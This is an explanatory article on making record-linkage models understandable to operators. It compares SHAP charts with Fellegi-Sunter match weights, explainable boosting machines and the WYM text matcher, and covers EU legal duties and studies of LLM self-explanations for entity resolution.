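| Importance shows cause | Plausible | A bar for sex might seem to show that being a woman prevents links, when the cause is changed surnames |
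| A log-odds bar is a change in probability | Plausible | Both kinds of SHAP chart look alike |
| A negative bar for date of birth means that the dates conflict | Plausible | Some models treat a blank date as a different date |
| A split point is the match threshold | Plausible | Both are often numbers between 0 and 1 |

Discounting a bar is an especially tempting mistake because SHAP values add up to the score. One group of students argued that a person's score was low mainly because the model had treated a capital gain as evidence against a high income, which they found counter-intuitive. They may have been right to doubt the model, but as with the Anas' name similarity, subtracting the bar doesn't give the score the model would produce if the capital gain were different.

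Confusing a score with a probability could do more harm because people rely heavily on the score. In the written reflections that Weerts and colleagues analysed, people cited the score as evidence more often than anything except the features of the case itself. They call this concerning because raw scores are often poorly calibrated.

### What EU law requires operators to know

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that use them instructions covering accuracy, known limits and how to interpret the output. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and override it. The Act doesn't require importance charts or SHAP values. A matching model may count as high-risk if an organisation uses it in areas such as policing, migration or public benefits, but the Act's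 introduction lists detecting duplicate applications as an example of a narrow task that can be exempt, unless the system profiles people. Under the original text, these duties apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so organisations should check the amended text for the current date. A separate duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI took effect on 2 February 2025, and the same proposal would weaken it. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, protects the people in the records rather than the operators, and entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. SHAP charts may not be enough to provide that. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of explanations under that regulation, participants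 found SHAP plots confusing and two thought they could mislead, although some said a plot could show a customer where to ask further questions.

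## Would a matching model that can be read directly serve operators better?

Importance and SHAP charts describe models that are too large to read. An organisation could instead use a model whose score is a short sum, so the terms themselves explain the score. Fellegi and Sunter's method, which dates from the 1960s, is such a model for record linkage.

### Deriving a match weight

Fellegi and Sunter's rule uses a single ratio for the whole pattern of agreement. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free linkage software from the UK's Ministry of Justice, splits this ratio by field. For each field, m is the probability of the observed result (such as identical dates of birth) if the two records match, and u is its probability if they don't. The match weight is

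w = log₂(m/u)

Errors and changes in the data lower m below 1, so m mostly measures data quality, while u measures how often records of two different people agree by coincidence. Two different people have the same sex about half the time, but they share a date of birth only about once in 10,000 pairs if their ages are spread evenly over 30 years.

By Bayes' rule, each comparison multiplies the odds of a match by m/u. If the fields agree independently of one another, among matches and also among non-matches, the ratios for all the fields multiply together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

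total weight = log₂(λ/(1 − λ)) + w₁ + w₂ + …

Here λ is the share of pairs that match before any comparison. Adding 1 to the total doubles the odds of a match, and a total of 0 means a probability of 0.5.

The counts behind the example tree give these weights:

| Comparison | m | u | Match weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same date of birth | 0.90 | 0.033 | +4.75 |
| Different date of birth | 0.10 | 0.967 | −3.27 |
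| Similar names | 0.94 | 0.551 | +0.77 |
| Dissimilar names | 0.06 | 0.449 | −2.90 |

The Anas start at log₂(0.1/0.9) = −3.17. Their date of birth adds 4.75 and their names add 0.77, for a total of about 2.4, which gives odds of 5.1 to 1, or a probability of 0.84. The tree's score was 0.956, and the difference comes entirely from the assumption of independence.

Software can also estimate the weights without labels, by alternately guessing which pairs match and recalculating m and u. This is a big advantage because labelled pairs are seldom available, as Robach, van de Wiel and Hof note in *FlexRL* (2026). Weights estimated this way also can't reflect the habits of human reviewers.

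### Two waterfall charts that look alike

Splink's *waterfall_chart* page describes a chart that draws this sum for one pair. The first bar is the starting value, each further bar is the weight of one comparison, and the last bar is the total. A field can have an extra bar for how common the particular value is, since sharing a rare first name is stronger evidence than sharing a common one. The pair in Splink's guide has these weights:

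| Bar | Match weight | Running total | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −6.67 | −6.67 | 0.01 |
| First name | +4.74 | −1.93 | 0.21 |
| Surname | +6.49 | 4.56 | 0.96 |
| Date of birth | −1.97 | 2.59 | 0.86 |
| City | −1.12 | 1.47 | 0.73 |
| Email | +8.00 | 9.47 | 0.999 |

An operator can see that the date of birth and the city count against this match, but that the email address outweighs them. The operator could reasonably check whether two relatives share that email address.

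A SHAP waterfall looks much the same, but the size of each bar can also depend on the pair's other fields. A match weight depends only on its own field, so in the example a matching date of birth always adds 4.75. The path-dependent SHAP value of a matching date is +0.740 when the names are similar and +0.379 when they aren't. A developer could print every match weight in a model on one page, which is impossible for the SHAP values of a large ensemble.

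The bars also have different zero points. A match weight of zero means that a field is no evidence either way, whereas a SHAP value of zero means that the field has the same effect as in the average pair. If interventional SHAP explained the match-weight model itself, the Anas' bars would be 7.06 for the date and 1.51 for the names, because the average candidate pair has weights of −2.31 and −0.74. The two values can even have opposite signs. If a date with one wrong digit had a weight of −1, which is mild evidence against a match, its SHAP value would be about +1.3, because most candidate pairs have worse dates.

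Operators can safely do arithmetic with match weights to see how different evidence would change the probability, which they can't do by subtracting a SHAP bar. If the Anas' names were dissimilar, +0.77 would become −2.90 and the probability would be 0.29, so the link would fail at a threshold of 0.5. Removing the names bar altogether gives 0.75, which is exactly the share of true matches among pairs with the same date of birth.

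Missing values can have their own weight. The Australian Bureau of Statistics divides the rate at which a field is missing among matches by the rate among non-matches, then takes the logarithm. If blanks are equally common in both groups, the weight is zero. A blank date of birth then has no bar, so an operator can't mistake it for a conflicting date.

### When fields don't agree independently

The rule that leaves the fewest pairs for review is optimal only if the user knows the probability of each whole pattern of agreement, as Winkler (2000) points out. Multiplying the fields' separate probabilities can give the wrong figure. For example, two different people with the same first name are more likely than average to share a surname, because both kinds of name vary by ethnicity (Resnick 2017, *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*).

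Suppose, for example, that a population consists of two equal-sized communities with no names in common, and that within each community two random people share a first name 2 percent of the time and a surname 2 percent of the time. Across the whole population, each kind of agreement has a probability of 1 percent. If the two were independent, both would occur in 0.01 percent of non-matching pairs, but the true figure is 0.02 percent. By assuming independence, the model overstates the odds of a match by a factor of two for every pair that agrees on both names, and no bar in the chart shows this error.

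In the example data, the sum instead understates the evidence for the Anas. If the two fields were independent among non-matches, about 17 non-matches would have the same date of birth and similar names, but only 4 do. Blocking can cause this pattern, because pairs that don't share a date of birth often pass blocking only if their names are similar. Splink's sample code avoids this distortion by estimating u from randomly drawn pairs.

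At a threshold of 0.5, the match weights link the same 90 pairs as the tree. But an organisation that had set a threshold of 0.9 based on its costs would link none of these pairs, although 96 percent of them are true matches.

Near-duplicate comparators cause much larger errors. If the model counted 13 interchangeable name similarities as separate evidence, similar names would add 10.0 instead of 0.77. The 500 pairs with similar names and different dates of birth would all score 0.92, even though 492 of them are false. A match-weight model therefore needs one comparison per field, with several levels of agreement if necessary.

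### Additive models that learn from labels

An explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of model developed at Microsoft Research, is trained on labelled pairs. Like ordinary boosting, it adds up many small trees, but each tree uses only one feature. All the trees for a feature combine into one curve, and a pair's log-odds of matching are a constant plus the height of each curve at the pair's values. An EBM can also add maps for a few interactions between two features.

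*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBMs as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests, with exact explanations of individual predictions. This claim is about prediction in general and doesn't come from a test on record matching.

Training reduces the problem of dependent fields because the program fits all the terms together. An additive model with one term for dates and one for names, fitted to the example data, would give the Anas 0.935. Adding a map for the combination would bring the score to 0.956, but the chart would have a third bar, for "date and names together", which is harder to explain.

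Training doesn't make overlapping features readable, though. EBM training cycles through the features, so each of 13 interchangeable name comparators would get roughly a thirteenth of the effect of names, and each of their curves would be almost flat. Logistic regression can be even harder to read. In Cuffe and Goldschlag's regression on all 26 of MAMBA's comparators, 8 have negative coefficients, although all 26 measure similarity. A waterfall chart would represent that model exactly, but it would show closer agreement on a name lowering the match score.

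### What does readability cost in accuracy?

Three studies compared additive models with random forests on the same records:

| Data | Training pairs | Additive model | Its precision and recall | Forest's precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses (MAMBA) | 1,900 | Logistic regression | 0.915 and 0.926 | About 0.95 on both |
| Iowa census, 1915 to 1940 | 38,091 | Probit regression | 0.858 and 0.879 | 0.868 and 0.756 |
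| Texas criminal records | 1,000,000 | Naive Bayes | 0.88 and 0.81 | 0.93 and 0.88 |

The loss looks small in the business data, but the regression in the table has 8 perverse coefficients. Cuffe and Goldschlag also tried a regression that an operator could read, with one average score for the name and one for the address. Its precision was 0.877 and its recall was 0.846.

The Iowa result favours the simple model, a probit. Feigenbaum (2016), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Census Record Linking*, matched boys in an Iowa state census to adult men in the 1940 federal census. Probit is closely related to logistic regression, and its coefficients are easy to compare. Other things being equal, a birth year that is off by one lowers the score as much as a 0.07 drop in surname similarity.

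Feigenbaum's forest had a precision of 0.947 and a recall of 0.973 on the training data, so it had clearly overfitted. But his thresholds may have made its test result look worse than necessary. To count as a match, a candidate had to score above one threshold and beat the second-best candidate by a certain ratio. He tuned both values on the training pairs, where a forest's scores for true matches are too high. Values chosen there would be too strict for new pairs, which fits the pattern of good precision and poor recall. Tuning on pairs that the trees had not seen might have closed much of the gap.

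The inputs also differed. Feigenbaum chose them by hand, with separate terms for birth years that are one, two or three years apart, for phonetic codes, and for the number of rival candidates. These terms let the probit model include some of the curved and stepped effects that a forest fits automatically. MAMBA's regression used only raw similarity scores, each with a linear effect.

Of the nine models Gross and Mueller-Smith tested on the Texas data, six have a precision between 0.92 and 0.94. Recall varies more, from 0.72 to 0.89 across all nine, so the models differ mainly in how many of the less obvious matches they find. The traditional match-weight model, which counted two names as agreeing if their similarity was at least 0.85, had the lowest recall. A version that estimated a smooth curve of weights, shown in the table, raised recall from 0.72 to 0.81 and lowered precision only from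 0.90 to 0.88. Much of the traditional model's disadvantage therefore came from reducing each similarity to yes or no, which an additive model doesn't have to do.

The forest still did better, and with a million training pairs it had little risk of overfitting. But none of the nine is an EBM or a standard logistic regression. The closest may be the perceptron, a neural network that in its simplest form resembles logistic regression. It had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.85. A well-designed additive model might therefore come within a few points of the forest on records of people. An organisation can test this with little effort by training both on the same pairs.

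Recent comparisons suggest that the quality of the fields matters more than the type of model. Messier and colleagues found in 2025 that classical models were more than adequate for linking shelter records by name and date of birth. In October 2026, Dasanaike compared Splink and fastLink, a similar package, with two systems based on language models. Every method linked nearly all the North Carolina voters correctly. When he altered the records in controlled ways, the match-weight packages handled misspellings, nicknames and missing values, but failed when first names and surnames were swapped or written in different scripts. A forest that used the same string similarities would probably fail too, because its inputs would lack the necessary information.

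The choice of match-weight model can also matter. In simulations by Robach and colleagues, fastLink found 51 percent of true links, and 30 percent of the links it made were false. Their own model, which allows for values such as postcodes to change over time, found 57 percent of true links, and 18 percent of the links it made were false. The simulated data closely followed that model's assumptions, so the comparison favours it.

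### Readable does not mean understood

Like SHAP values in log-odds, match weights have the drawback that a bar's length doesn't show how much the probability changes. In Splink's example, email has the longest bar but raises the probability only from 0.73 to 0.999, while surname raises it from 0.21 to 0.96. Operators need to learn to read the bars as strength of evidence and the final figure as the probability.

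There is little evidence on whether a directly readable model would serve operators better. In Kaur and colleagues' study, most participants missed the planted errors, although 6 of the 11 had a directly readable model. No published experiment seems to have tested whether operators make better decisions with match weights than with SHAP charts. A readable model would also give the 4 false pairs in the Anas' group the same bars as the 86 true ones.

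The case for match weights is therefore that people can check them. If a weight looks wrong, a developer can trace it to its m and u values and count pairs to see whether those values are right. Splink recommends its chart for this kind of spot check, and suggests adding a level of agreement or retraining when a pair gets an implausible score.

### Matching free text

Product listings and company descriptions don't divide neatly into fields with one comparison each, so *Interpretable Entity Matching with WYM* (Baraldi, Del Buono and colleagues, 2023) builds a sum from words instead. WYM (Why do You Match?) uses a language model to pair words with similar meanings across two records. Each pair or unpaired word is a "decision unit". A neural network scores the units, and a logistic regression combines summaries of those scores. WYM then traces the regression's result back to the units, so that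 their impacts and a constant add up to the log-odds of a match.

For two listings of the same song, the shared title "x2cu" contributed +3.246 and the unpaired word "because" contributed −0.578. Such contributions add up exactly to the model's score, but this last step is the only one an operator can read. It shows how much "because" counted, but not why the neural network scored it that way.

WYM's F1 averaged 0.852 over 12 benchmark datasets, compared with 0.927 for DITTO, a matcher that offers no such explanation. WYM often paired product codes that were similar but not identical. On one set of product listings, allowing only identical codes to be paired raised F1 from 0.645 to 0.754. Readable units help expose this error, because a chart would show two different codes side by side as evidence for a match.

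General-purpose language models now match such listings without special training and can explain their answers in the same response. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), Teofili, Firmani and colleagues tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets. All three had an F1 above 0.9 on the listings where WYM had scored 0.645. The models' training data may have included these public benchmarks, and they scored lower, between 0.74 and 0.85, on two new sets of fictional books and car parts.

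The models' explanations were much less reliable than their matches. Each model ranked the fields or words by importance and also proposed a change to the records that would reverse its decision. Rewording the request often changed the ranking considerably. Removing a model's highest-ranked words often affected its decisions less than a faithful ranking would imply. The two explanations also conflicted, since on average at most 5 percent of the words a model proposed to change were among those it had ranked as most important.

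All three models now have successors, so the exact figures may be out of date. But the models generated their explanations as extra text, which was not guaranteed to reflect the calculation behind the match. Methods such as CERTA and LEMON, which alter the records and rerun the model, were significantly more trustworthy, but each alteration requires another call to the model. ELLMER, a compromise by Teofili and colleagues, uses the model's own explanations to decide which words to test. It was about as reliable as the full tests, at as little as a tenth of the cost.
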